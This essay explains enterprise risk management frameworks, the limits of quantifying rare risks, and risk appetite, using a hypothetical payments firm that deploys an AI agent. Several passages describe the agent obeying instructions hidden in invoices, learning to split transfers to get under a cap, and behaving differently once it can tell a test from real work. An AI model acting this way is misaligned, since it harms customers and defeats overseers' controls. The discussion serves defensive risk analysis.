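# Enterprise risk management and risks that resist quantification

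## How enterprise risk management works

Enterprise risk management (ERM) means managing all of an organisation's risks through one process tied to its objectives. The organisation lists the events that could help or hurt those objectives, judges how likely and how serious each is, compares the result with the amount of risk it is willing to take, and puts a named person in charge of each risk. Banks, hospitals, universities and ministries use some version of this process.

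Two documents shape much of the practice: a framework from COSO, a coalition of American accounting and finance associations, and a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Neither requires an organisation to use numbers. It can simply call a risk "high", and for some risks, such as the misbehaviour of a new AI system, it may have little choice. But several later steps in the process involve comparing or adding the results of earlier ones, which is hard to do with verbal ratings.

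### From separate departments to one process

Before ERM, the department that first encountered a risk managed it. An insurance manager bought cover against fire and liability, safety engineers dealt with accidents, and the treasurer hedged currencies and interest rates, each with a separate budget and vocabulary. Nobody added up the exposures, so a firm could insure heavily against a small loss while no department was responsible for a much larger one. Some risks also start in one part of an organisation and affect another, which is one reason COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) gives for managing them together.

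ERM existed before the scandals that made it popular. Enron collapsed in December 2001 and WorldCom the following summer, both after hiding the true state of their accounts, and in 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act required executives of listed companies to certify their accounts and assess their internal controls over financial reporting, but it did not require ERM. Many of them used a control framework that COSO had published in 1992. Companies therefore already had the staff, the auditors and the habit of documentation when COSO published its first ERM framework in 2004, which extended its guidance from financial reporting to business risks in general. *Coso releases ERM Integrated Framework* reported that COSO had planned to publish in July but delayed the framework so that more industries could comment.

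### The COSO and ISO frameworks

COSO replaced that text in September 2017 with the current framework, which is voluntary, as IAS Plus' *COSO’s Updated ERM Framework* notes. The framework has five components and twenty principles.

| Component | Principles |
|---|---|
| Governance and culture | 1–5: board oversight of risk, operating structures, desired culture, commitment to core values, capable staff |
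| Strategy and objective-setting | 6–9: business context, risk appetite, alternative strategies, business objectives |
| Performance | 10–14: identifying risks, assessing severity, prioritising, responding, taking a portfolio view |
| Review and revision | 15–17: substantial change, review of risk and performance, improvement of ERM itself |
| Information, communication and reporting | 18–20: information systems, communication, reporting |

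The third row covers what most people would recognise as risk management. The other rows cover who decides and what they are trying to achieve, and COSO insists that ERM "is not a function or department". Its main addition in 2017 was to make risk part of choosing a strategy. Managers had usually picked a strategy and then asked what might upset it. COSO wants them also to ask whether the strategy fits the organisation's mission and what risks each alternative would bring. It claims that the most significant causes of lost value lie in these two neglected areas, though its summary gives no data to support this.

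ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually called ISO 31000, is much shorter, at sixteen pages, and has three parts. Eight principles describe good risk management: it should be integrated into all activities, structured and comprehensive, customised, inclusive of stakeholders, dynamic, based on the best available information, alert to human and cultural factors, and continually improving. ISO uses "framework" more narrowly, to mean the arrangements that keep this work going, from top management's commitment through design and implementation to evaluation and improvement. The process is the series of steps that people apply to actual risks.

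The two texts overlap a good deal, but COSO writes for boards and executives and begins with strategy, while ISO writes for anyone managing any risk. A team can run ISO's process on a single project. COSO devotes a principle (number 14) to the combined view of all risks, whereas ISO mentions combinations of risks only as one thing to consider when setting criteria. ISO also leaves the choice of techniques to a companion standard, IEC 31010. ISO 31000 is guidance only, so nobody can obtain a certificate of compliance with it.

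Neither framework had a successor in force by mid-2026. ISO confirmed its text in 2023, but the catalogue entry for ISO's *Risk management* (2018) now lists it as "to be revised". The revision began on 11 October 2024, according to the German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Risk management*. The third edition is now a committee draft whose comment period has closed, a stage that the Serbian standards institute's list of ISO projects dates to 1 March 2026. COSO (2026) announced a paper in May called *From Guidance to Action*, which the accounting firm RSM describes as guidance on applying the 2017 framework. Nine years after COSO published that framework, subtitled "Integrating with Strategy and Performance", only 7% of ERM programmes are fully integrated into strategy decisions, according to Accounting Today's *COSO offers risk management guidance*.

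### What counts as a risk

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect here is any deviation, good or bad, from what the organisation expected, so a surge of new customers and a wave of fraud both count.

The definition annoyed specialists as soon as it appeared in the 2009 edition. The consultant David Hillson (2009), in *The Definition Debate*, pointed out that, read literally, it treats a delay or an overspend as the risk, when these are only consequences of an uncertain event. He preferred "an uncertainty that, if it occurs, will have an effect on objectives". He thought the difference mattered in practice because people who see risk as the effect will spend their effort on cleaning up, while those who see it as the uncertainty will try to prevent the event. Hillson overstated his case when he wrote that every earlier standard had defined risk his way, since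 his own table includes a 2008 British standard with the same wording as ISO's. ISO kept the definition in 2018, with a note that people usually express risk through its sources, potential events, consequences and likelihood. In daily use, that note answers most of Hillson's objection because it includes potential events.

The geographer John Adams made a broader complaint in his paper *ISO 31000*. He had read the standard's 2009 edition several times and still did not know what he was expected to do. He counted 34 uses of "appropriate" in 26 pages, and 105 such terms in all when he added "effective", "relevant", "comprehensive" and similar words. He argued that readers project whatever they already believe onto these terms. He also objected that ISO had invented its own meaning for "risk", which every ordinary dictionary treats as something bad. COSO then treated risk as bad as well, but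 by 2017 it was also writing of positive and negative aspects of risk. The 2018 edition of ISO 31000 defines eight terms, down from the 29 Adams found, but its guidance to managers still includes allocating "appropriate resources". A fraud team with years of loss data can work out an appropriate budget for itself, but a team facing something that has never happened gets little help from this wording.

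Safety engineers use a different idea of risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, is written for people who draft product-safety standards. It defines risk as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm, where harm means injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. This definition leaves out upside and the organisation's objectives. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) summarises the guide as concerned with harm to people, which is its main use but narrower than its text. The workplace-safety standard ISO 45001 does limit its definition to people, counting only injury and ill health. The EU's railway agency (ERA) reproduces that definition in *Occupational health and safety risk / OH&S risk*.

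The two definitions also differ in who decides what risk is acceptable. Under ISO 31000, the organisation sets its own criteria to reflect its values, objectives and resources, with regard to its obligations and to stakeholders' views. ISO/IEC Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to "the current values of society". A company that could injure outsiders with little loss to itself might therefore meet its own criteria under ISO 31000 while posing a risk that Guide 51 would not count as tolerable. Roughly for this reason, Ziosi and colleagues use ISO 31000 for the outline of their review of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and Guide 51 for much of its content. However, Guide 51 includes probability in its definition of risk, and people working on frontier AI find probability the hardest quantity to supply.

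### The process in a payments firm

A hypothetical payments firm faces three risks. Card fraud causes about 400 losses a year, averaging £250 each. The firm's data centre has failed twice in ten years, costing about £2 million each time. The firm has also just let an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks on its own, work inside customers' accounts. The agent could move money without authority, though it has not yet done so.

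Under ISO's process, the firm first defines which activities it is looking at (scope), what surrounds them (context), and how it will measure likelihood and consequence and how much risk it may take (criteria). COSO calls that amount of risk "risk appetite". Suppose the firm decides to act on any risk with an expected loss above £250,000 a year. Expected loss is probability multiplied by loss, summed over the possible outcomes. For recurring losses, it is the average number a year times the average size. This rule works for fraud and outages, but the firm needs a different kind of criterion for the agent, perhaps a flat ban on any transfer that a customer has not requested. A ban can be precise without using probabilities, but the firm can't use it to work out how much money enforcement is worth.

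Identification is the step least affected by missing numbers. The firm records causes, events and consequences in its risk register, whether or not it controls the source. It can list "agent moves money without authority" as easily as "card fraud". Making the list complete is harder. The fraud team learns most of the ways criminals steal from four hundred cases a year, but staff have to imagine how the agent could go wrong, such as by misreading a request or following an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an invoice.

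At the analysis stage, the three risks differ in how well their rates are known. Expected fraud losses are 400 × £250, or £100,000 a year. The fraud rate is well known, because if losses occur independently, a count of 400 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 360 to 440. Expected outage losses are 0.2 × £2 million, or £400,000 a year, but on the same assumption, two failures in ten years fit any true rate from about one in forty years to seven in ten years, so the expected loss could be anywhere from £48,000 to £1.4 million a year. The agent has no past rate, so its expected loss cannot be calculated this way.

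ISO defines likelihood to include chances determined "objectively or subjectively, qualitatively or quantitatively", and it lets analysts use words, figures or both. It acknowledges that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify and that this matters when the consequences are severe. Its only advice for such cases is that combining several techniques generally gives more insight. It leaves the firm to decide which techniques to use and what to do if their results conflict.

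Analysts commonly report two levels for each risk: inherent risk, before controls, and residual risk, after them. ISO 31000 defines neither term and refers only to the "remaining risk" after treatment, but Guide 51 defines residual risk in much the same sense. The firm's 400 frauds are already a residual figure, because its filters were running all year. If the filters also stopped 3,600 attempts of the same average size, the inherent risk was about £1 million and the filters saved £900,000. For the agent, both levels are guesses, and so is the difference between them, which is the only measure of what a control achieves. A firm that rates the agent "high" before controls and "medium" after them is assuming that the controls work. ISO warns that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

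During evaluation, the firm compares these results with its criteria. Fraud falls below the £250,000 line. The central estimate for the outage is above it, though the range extends well above and below the line. The agent cannot be placed on either side, and it cannot be ranked by expected loss. Managers can put it last because nothing has happened, or first because the worst case is dreadful, but the data support neither choice. One of the possible decisions ISO lists is to "undertake further analysis". That is sensible for a month, but ISO sets no limit on how long the analysis may go on while the agent keeps working.

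Managers usually sort treatments into avoiding, reducing, transferring or accepting the risk. ISO's list splits reduction into removing the source, changing the likelihood and changing the consequences, and adds taking more risk to pursue an opportunity. For the data centre, the firm can compare costs. A second power supply that halves the failure rate would cost £300,000 and save £200,000 a year. It would pay for itself in eighteen months, or in more than twelve years if the true failure rate is at the bottom of the range.

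The firm cannot do that calculation for the agent, but it still has good options. It can keep the agent out of customers' accounts, or cap each transfer and the daily total, which limits the most it can lose in a day to a known amount. Neither step requires a probability, as long as the cap holds. Insurance is a weaker option because it would repay the firm but leave the agent just as likely to misdirect a customer's money. For that reason, Ziosi and colleagues do not count transferring or accepting a risk as mitigation. Guide 51 goes further than ISO 31000 by ranking the measures, with design changes first, guards second and warnings to users last. A designer can follow that order without estimating how often failures will occur.

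The firm monitors, reviews, consults and keeps records throughout this process, and ISO expects it to revisit earlier steps as it learns. How fast it can learn depends on how often things go wrong. The fraud team expects about 100 losses a quarter and would immediately notice a rise to 140. Data-centre failures are much rarer. Even if the risk had not changed, there would be about a one in seven chance of four or more failures in the next decade, so four would be weak evidence that the risk had risen. A quiet year with the agent may mean that the controls are good, or that nobody has yet sent it the wrong invoice. The firm can count the transfers that its cap refuses, but it would have to guess how that count relates to the transfers that the cap would miss.

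## Why some risks resist quantification

The payments firm has no loss history for its AI agent, but that is only one of five problems that can prevent an organisation from putting a sound figure on a risk. The process that produces the losses may also change faster than data accumulate. People may be unable to list the possible outcomes, or to express different harms in the same unit. Whoever or whatever causes the losses may also react to being measured. Waiting for more data provides the missing history but helps much less with the other four problems.

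### Five obstacles

A short record without losses is weak evidence that a risk is small, though managers often treat it as a sign that it is. Suppose a firm's head office has not flooded in ten years. If the chance of a flood is *p* each year and the years are independent, the chance of ten dry years is (1 − *p*)^10. This falls below 0.05 only when *p* exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so ten dry years rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above that level. Even if the chance of a flood were 20% a year, about one decade in nine would be dry. The firm would need about 300 dry years to bring the limit down to 1% a year.

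The agent's record is shorter still. If it works for 90 days without an incident, the same reasoning excludes only rates above about twelve incidents a year. Counting transfers instead of days makes the record look longer but doesn't change the answer. At 10,000 transfers a day, the agent has made 900,000 transfers without an error, which excludes error rates above about 3.3 per million. At that rate, the 3.65 million transfers it makes in a year would again produce about twelve errors.

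These sums assume that *p* stays the same, but it can change when the agent's supplier replaces the underlying model. Showing that the chance of an incident is below 1% a month takes about 300 clean months, or 25 years. If the supplier replaced the model every six months, the firm would use fifty models in that time, and it could pool their records only by assuming that they behave alike. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, by the economist Frank Knight (1921), gives a standard example of careless grouping. American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the population of the United States, but this did not show that the Philippines were healthier, because a general population mixes ages and occupations with very different death rates. Pooling the models' records could be a similar mistake, because a new model may have a different incident rate from its predecessors.

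Some risks lack even a list of possible outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts frontier AI with medicine. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like, how to test for it and roughly what it costs. Medicine took more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems needed to count such cases, and AI has nothing comparable. The probabilities of all the outcomes have to add up to one, so if an outcome is missing from the list, the analyst has either given its probability to the others or left an unknown amount unassigned.

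One remedy is to invent possible outcomes. Carpenter and colleagues point to the American terrorism-insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, though no such attack has happened there. They want teams to write equally detailed AI catastrophe scenarios and underwriters to price them, and they accept that this would not remove the ambiguity. Each new scenario adds to the list of possible outcomes without showing how many are still missing.

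Harms with no common unit are hard to compare even when their probabilities are known. The firm's agent might send money to a thief, or it might reveal a customer's new address to a violent former partner. To calculate an expected loss, the firm has to value both in pounds. If a theft that costs £300,000 and a leak of 100 addresses are equally likely, the theft is three times as serious when the firm values each exposed address at £1,000, but the leak is worse at £5,000. More data about either incident would not settle which is worse, because the managers disagree about what a customer's safety is worth. They can agree on a price, as courts do when they award damages, but that is a decision about values, and the people at risk may object to it.

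Finally, a measurement can change what it measures. If the fraud team blocks every payment above £500, thieves will start charging £490, and the number of blocked payments will fall while the fraud continues. Staff who earn a bonus for a low incident count may stop reporting incidents. Similarly, if engineers retrain the agent until the firm's cap blocks fewer transfers, it may learn to split large transfers into small ones. An AI model that can tell a test from real work could also pass the test and then behave differently in customers' accounts.

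Risk analysts usually sort uncertainty by whether learning more would reduce it. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, separate natural variability, which remains even with complete information, from lack of knowledge, which better data or models can reduce. They treat ignorance as a further category, in which analysts cannot meaningfully give even a range. A missing flood record is a lack of knowledge, and collecting observations helps reduce it. An AI failure that no one has thought of falls under ignorance, because someone has to imagine it before anyone can collect observations of it.

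### Does every uncertainty have a probability?

A risk may have a probability even if no one can determine it. Economists and philosophers began arguing about this in the 1920s, and the disagreement still affects what managers think a number in a risk register means.

Knight distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can calculate the chance of a six from the symmetry of a die. An insurer can't calculate the chance of a house fire that way, but can count fires among many similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no symmetry to reason from and too few similar cases to count, and can only make an estimate. Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. Later writers use "Knightian uncertainty" for a situation in which the possible outcomes are known but nobody can give them well-founded probabilities.

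Frank Knight cared about the difference between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty because he thought it explained profit. A champagne maker knows that a nearly constant share of the bottles will burst, so breakage is a known cost, like labour or glass. Insurance turns fire losses into a known cost by pooling the risks of many owners. Firms can treat any risk they can measure as a cost, and competition then builds that cost into the price. Knight argued that lasting profit comes only from bearing uncertainties that nobody can pool.

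Knight's position is milder than its reputation. He thought that cases formed a continuum and that hardly any decision was so unusual that it had no basis of comparison. He also insisted that business people make estimates, estimate how far to trust them, and act on both. But he denied that the resulting fraction measures an objective chance. He noticed that one can judge an estimate by the past record of the person who made it, which is the idea behind scoring expert forecasters today.

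John Maynard Keynes went further in 1921. He held that some probabilities have no numerical value, and that people cannot always say even which of two is greater. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he thought, there may be no rational way to judge whether rain is more likely than not, and a walker might as well decide arbitrarily whether to take an umbrella. He considered the objection that underwriters at Lloyd's of London would quote a price on almost anything. In August 1912 they charged 60% of the sum insured to cover a loss if Woodrow Wilson became president, 30% for Taft and 20% for Roosevelt. A broker who sold the same amount of cover on each candidate would collect 110% of that amount and pay out 100%, whichever of them won. The prices had to cover the payout, but they did not have to be reasoned estimates of the chances.

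Keynes (1937), later defending his economics in *The General Theory of Employment*, wrote that there was no scientific basis for assigning a probability to the price of copper or the rate of interest twenty years ahead. "We simply do not know," he wrote, but the need to act makes people behave as if they had multiplied every prospect by its probability and added up the results. He thought such methods, "made for a well-panelled Board Room and a nicely regulated market", were liable to collapse (quoted in Zappia, 2016). A risk committee that receives an expected loss for the AI agent is in much the position he described.

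The mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey thought Keynes was being evasive when he said that some probabilities have no numerical value. In a review of Keynes's theory, Ramsey (1922) compared him to a surveyor who gives a mountain hidden in mist a "non-numerical height" because he cannot see whether it is taller than the others. The comparison assumes that a probability, like a mountain's height, has a value before anyone measures it. Keynes thought a probability was a relation between a conclusion and the evidence for it, so better evidence would produce a new probability rather than a clearer view of the old one. Ramsey needed another account of what the number measured, and a few years later he proposed that it was a person's degree of belief, as shown by the bets they will accept.

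The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the same idea independently. Suppose a manager thinks 60p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the agent misdirects money this year, and 50p for one that pays £1 if it does not. A colleague can sell her both tickets for £1.10. Exactly one will pay, so she loses 10p whatever the agent does. If her prices added up to 90p, the colleague could buy both tickets from her, and she would again lose 10p. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if her prices add up to £1. De Finetti showed that avoiding every such loss means following the ordinary rules of probability.

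In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities from a person's choices in general. Anyone whose preferences satisfy his seven postulates of rationality behaves as if they had given each event a single probability and then picked the option with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of how much they value its possible outcomes. On this view the payments firm already has a probability for the agent, and its managers can find it by asking themselves which bets they would take.

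De Finetti's argument is strong but establishes less than a risk register needs. It requires a manager to name one price at which she will both buy and sell a bet, which no underwriter at Lloyd's would do. Coherence also doesn't determine which price she should name. If a bet pays £1, she avoids a sure loss by pricing it at 1p and the opposite bet at 99p, just as she would with prices of 60p and 40p.

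Evidence narrows such differences slowly when events are rare. Suppose two managers are assessing the office with ten dry years. One began by treating every value of *p* from zero to one as equally likely, and the standard updating rule now gives her a flood probability of one in twelve, about 8%. The other began at 1%, holding that view as firmly as if it rested on ten years of observations, and is now at 0.5%. Both applied the rule correctly to the same data, but one figure is about seventeen times the other. Subjectivists reply that shared data will eventually bring the two estimates together, but for a flood that comes once a century, that will take much longer than either manager's career.

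### Ellsberg's urn

Savage meant his postulates as advice that a thoughtful person would accept on reflection. Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), looked for cases in which thoughtful people would reject that advice. His best-known example is an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and participants bet on its colour. The full problem uses four bets, and the version on EconPort, an online collection of economics experiments, pays $100 for a correct one.

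| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B: black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| C: red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| D: black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People typically prefer A to B and D to C, but no single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must think red more likely than black. If they also prefer D to C, they must think black or yellow more likely than red or yellow. Removing yellow from both sides means they think black more likely than red, which contradicts the first choice. How much they value money makes no difference, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

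The choices break Savage's sure-thing principle, under which people should ignore any outcome where two options pay the same. On yellow, A and B both pay nothing, and C and D both pay $100. Without the yellow column, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

Savage's defenders conclude that the usual choices are mistakes, like errors in arithmetic. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave them an argument for this. Suppose you toss a coin and take A on heads and D on tails, while your friend takes B on heads and C on tails. If you prefer A to B and D to C, you should prefer your gamble to your friend's. But whichever ball is drawn, each of you has a one in two chance of $100, so the two gambles are worth the same.

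Raiffa's argument shows that people with the usual preferences give something up, but it does not quite show that they are irrational. The coin removes the uncertainty about the urn by balancing one bet against another, and a person who dislikes that uncertainty can consistently be indifferent once it is gone. The error theory also does not explain why people stick to their choices. Ellsberg described the behaviour as deliberate and orderly, and found that many reasonable people did not wish to follow the postulates. They seemed to act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates implied. This may be sensible when somebody else fills the urn, as when a criminal who sends the payments firm an invoice knows more about its contents than the firm does.

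Knight also differs from some of his followers over the urn. He wrote that a man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would have to treat the colours as equally likely in a wager. The same assumption about Ellsberg's black and yellow balls gives each colour a probability of one third, which would make A and B equally good. Most people's choices show that they do not treat a one-third chance they have guessed as equal to one they have counted.

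An analyst using imprecise probabilities represents an uncertain belief by a set of probabilities instead of a single number, or by an interval such as "between 0 and 2/3" for black. The usual choices then fit a simple rule, that people prefer the bet with the higher minimum chance of winning. The minimums are one third against zero in the first pair, and two thirds against one third in the second. The statistician Peter Walley, who gave the theory its standard form in 1991, avoided de Finetti's trap by treating the lower end of the interval as the most a person would pay for a ticket and the upper end as the least they would sell it for. A manager who buys at 10p or less and sells at 40p or more won't suffer a sure loss, and she doesn't have to pretend to have a precise opinion.

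Intervals reflect the uncertainty in such cases better than single figures do, but they require further decisions. When two intervals overlap, they may not show which risk is larger, so the organisation needs an additional rule for choosing. Someone must also decide how wide to make the intervals. If an analyst allows every possible starting opinion, including those that evidence barely changes, the interval for the probability of a flood will still run from almost zero to almost one after a thousand years without one. Practitioners have been slow to adopt intervals. Kutej and Rass found that probabilistic methods still predominate in risk assessment, and they left imprecise probability out of their main classification because it was only partly aligned with the operational methods they were reviewing.

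### Can the firm measure its agent?

The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, revived Keynes's position in their popular book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). Carpenter and colleagues use "radical uncertainty" to mean that people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events, which goes beyond Knight's uncertainty. Kay had made a similar argument earlier, and Tax Research UK's *Just suppose we could say I don't know* (2012) quotes him on Keynes's example of interest rates twenty years ahead. Kay observed that twenty years after Keynes published his work on probability, it was 1941 and Britain was fighting for its existence. A table of past interest rates would not have included that war.

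Douglas Hubbard, a management consultant, argues in *How to Measure Anything* (2007) that anything that matters can be measured. He defines a measurement as any observation that reduces uncertainty and can be expressed as a quantity, so it need not be exact. Even a small sample can be informative. If the fraud team draws five of last year's 400 losses at random, the chance that the median of all 400 lies between the smallest and largest of the five is 1 − 2 × (1/2)^5, or about 94%. The team can't use this method on next year's attacks on the agent, because they haven't happened yet and so can't be sampled.

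Hubbard's approach still helps the firm to some extent. Engineers could send the agent 1,000 test invoices, each with a hidden instruction to pay a stranger. If it obeys 12 of them, the failure rate on these invoices is about 1.2%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.6% to 2.1%. This is much better than having no figure, and it is enough for some decisions. For example, if a rival agent obeys 120 of the same instructions, the firm has a good reason to avoid it, even without knowing how many attacks to expect.

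The firm needs the number of attacks per year to turn the failure rate into an annual loss. The calculation assumes that each successful attack costs £20,000 and that real attacks succeed as often as test attacks.

| Hostile invoices a year | Expected loss from the agent | Rank beside fraud (£100,000) and outages (£400,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | £24,000 | Last |
| 1,000 | £240,000 | Middle |
| 10,000 | £2.4 million | First |

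Hubbard would tell the firm to measure the attacks next, and that is good advice. Searching a month of incoming invoices for hidden instructions might rule out one end of the table. But those invoices would only show what criminals send before they learn that the agent can be fooled. One successful theft could lead to many more attempts, with instructions the engineers did not think to test.

Kay and King's objection applies more directly to failures that involve no hostile invoice. The agent might misread a change in tax rules and pay thousands of suppliers twice, or do something that no one at the firm has thought of. The test provides no information about either failure. Their argument is a persuasive reason not to present £240,000 as the agent's total risk, but it is not a reason to skip the test. Hubbard's claim is true largely because he defines measurement as a reduction in uncertainty,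 so an observation can count as a measurement and still leave the firm with a hundredfold range.

Somebody can always state a number, as Ramsey and Savage showed. A risk manager needs the number to stay steady enough for its intended use under any assumptions that informed people might reasonably make. The agent's figure is too unstable to rank its risk against fraud and outages, and the middle estimate falls just below the firm's £250,000 line for action only because of a guess about criminals. The figure may still be good enough for a narrower decision. If a second approval on large transfers costs £10,000 a year and halves the loss from hostile invoices, it prevents at least £12,000 of losses a year in every row of the table, so the firm should buy it. A monitoring system with the same effect at £100,000 a year would lose the firm £88,000 a year in the top row and gain it £1.1 million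 in the bottom one.

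## Risk appetite, tolerance and limits

The payments firm acts on any risk with an expected loss above £250,000 a year. The board has to choose that figure, because it can't be calculated from fraud or outage losses. This choice sets part of the firm's risk appetite, which is the types and amount of risk it will accept. Risk capacity is the larger amount that the firm could bear if it had to. For example, a firm with £10 million of capital could survive a £2 million loss from an outage but might be unwilling to risk one.

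A risk tolerance is a stated level of one particular risk that the organisation must not exceed. A limit turns the tolerance into a figure that staff can apply in their daily work. COSO instead uses "tolerance" to mean acceptable variation in performance around an objective. *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012), which COSO commissioned, gives the example of a health service that aims to treat every emergency patient within two hours but accepts that 5% of the time, patients whose lives are not in danger may wait up to four hours.

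### From the board to the fraud team

Rittenberg and Martens describe a lender that wants its losses on bad loans to stay within 0.25% of its loan portfolio and expects significant remedial action if they pass 0.28%. The payments firm can treat card fraud the same way. If it handles £100 million of card payments a year, its £100,000 of fraud losses is 0.1% of that total.

| Level | What the firm writes | Who can change it |
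|---|---|---|
| Board statement | We accept some fraud as the price of fast payments, and want losses near 0.1% of payments | Board |
| Tolerance | Losses must not exceed 0.15% of payments, or £150,000 a year | Board |
| Operating limit | No more than 44 frauds in a month | Risk committee |
| Breach report | Within five days, the head of fraud reports the size and cause of the excess and proposes a response | Risk committee |

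The monthly limit lets the firm act before a year's losses have built up. A normal month brings about 33 frauds. If they occur independently, there is about a 3% chance of 45 or more, so the team can expect a false alarm every two or three years. If the true rate rose to 600 a year, taking annual losses to £150,000, there would be a 78% chance of breaching the limit each month. The chance of missing the increase two months in a row would be about 5%.

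After a breach, the committee can tighten the filters, turn away some business or ask the board to raise the fraud limit. Raising the limit may be reasonable, for example if stricter filters would block thousands of honest customers. But the fraud team must not be able to raise its own limit, because it could then end any breach by doing so.

### Limits on very rare disasters

With 400 frauds a year, the firm can easily check whether it is within its tolerance. Aviation regulators also set tolerances for events they hope will never happen. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects the designers of an airliner to show that each system failure that could destroy the aircraft has a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

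That figure came from a rough calculation. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the allowance equally among them. An aircraft could therefore meet all hundred limits and still crash from a system failure once in ten million hours.

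A rate of one failure in a billion hours is too low to check by flying. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about a thousand years without a failure to demonstrate it with 95% confidence. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts. Two independent computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred comes from a shared fault, such as a software error, they will fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred times more often than the limit allows. The FAA's current rule for aircraft systems therefore also forbids designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure seems, and inspectors can apply this part of the rule without estimating a probability.

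Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats a person's risk of being killed by an accident at a nuclear site, if they are outside the site, as unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million a year. For accidents that would kill a hundred people or more, the thresholds are one in 100,000 and one in ten million a year.

Between the two levels, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The legal duty continues below the lower level, but inspectors seldom press for further reductions there. An English court explained what "reasonably practicable" means in 1949, in a case about a miner killed by a collapse underground. It said that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

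Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant and each has a one in 50,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. A new valve would halve that risk, preventing an expected 0.2 deaths over twenty years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the valve is worth £400,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it at a price of £1 million. Under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test, the operator may still have to buy it, because the law sets no fixed multiple for gross disproportion and a cost of two and a half times the benefit may not qualify.

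The operator can't calculate the benefit without the one-in-50,000 figure. British regulators usually begin by asking whether the operator follows recognised good practice, which works well for pressure vessels because engineers have built them for generations. The payments firm has much less established practice to follow for an AI agent operating in customers' accounts.

### Statements that no event could breach

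Many organisations describe their risk appetite in words. Rittenberg and Martens admit that phrases such as "low appetite" are vague and can be hard to apply, but they praise a health organisation for stating that it operates "within a low overall risk range" and has its lowest appetite for risks to safety and legal compliance. The statement helps a manager choose between safety and profit. But no number of injuries would contradict it, because the managers could always maintain that their appetite was low and they had been unlucky.

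A tolerance can include a number and still be hard to check. One of Rittenberg and Martens's sample tolerances is to accept no more than a 5% risk that a new line of business will cut operating earnings by more than 5% over ten years. If earnings then fall by 8%, the company may still have kept to its tolerance, since a 5% risk comes true one time in twenty. The company breaches the tolerance only if it goes ahead when the estimated risk is above 5%, and that estimate may come from the people who want to launch the business. Another of their examples is a likelihood of computer failure below 0.01%, with no period stated. A 0.01% chance per day means about one failure in 27 years, while the same chance per year means one in 10,000 years.

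The example of a wood manufacturer is much better. The manufacturer's target is one flaw per 1,000 board feet, and production staff may allow up to 1.5 flaws if cheaper materials save at least 10%. An inspector can count the flaws, and an accountant can check the saving.

In contrast, a single unauthorised transfer would breach a statement that the payments firm has "zero tolerance" for such transfers. Taken literally, the statement rules out using the agent, because nobody can show that the chance of an unauthorised transfer is zero. If the firm keeps the agent running, it accepts some risk without stating how much. Managers often use "zero tolerance" to mean that they will investigate or punish every violation. That may be a sensible policy, but it concerns what happens after a violation and gives staff a reason to hide one. Airmic, a British association of risk managers, reported a talk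 in which the accounting professor Michael Power attacked the "empty statements" that some organisations and regulators use.

The firm can improve the statement for its agent by adding a stopping rule to the £20,000 daily cap on payments. Staff compare every transfer with the customer's request, and after the first unauthorised transfer they switch the agent off until engineers find the cause. Some AI developers similarly name model abilities that will trigger extra safeguards. Staff can tell when such a statement has been breached and know what to do next, but the board still doesn't know how often to expect a breach.

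### Lehman Brothers' limits

Managers can get around even a precise limit if they are free to change it. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, a court appointed the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) found that the bank had an elaborate system of limits. Every day Lehman calculated a single figure for its exposure to market movements, defaults and one-off events, and compared this "risk appetite usage" with a firm-wide limit. The figure measured how much the bank could lose in a year while still making an acceptable profit.

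| Date | Firm-wide limit | Lehman's position | What directors heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2006 | Raised from $2.3bn to $3.3bn | Planning to invest more of its own money in property and risky loans | In January 2007, that the limit had risen and why |
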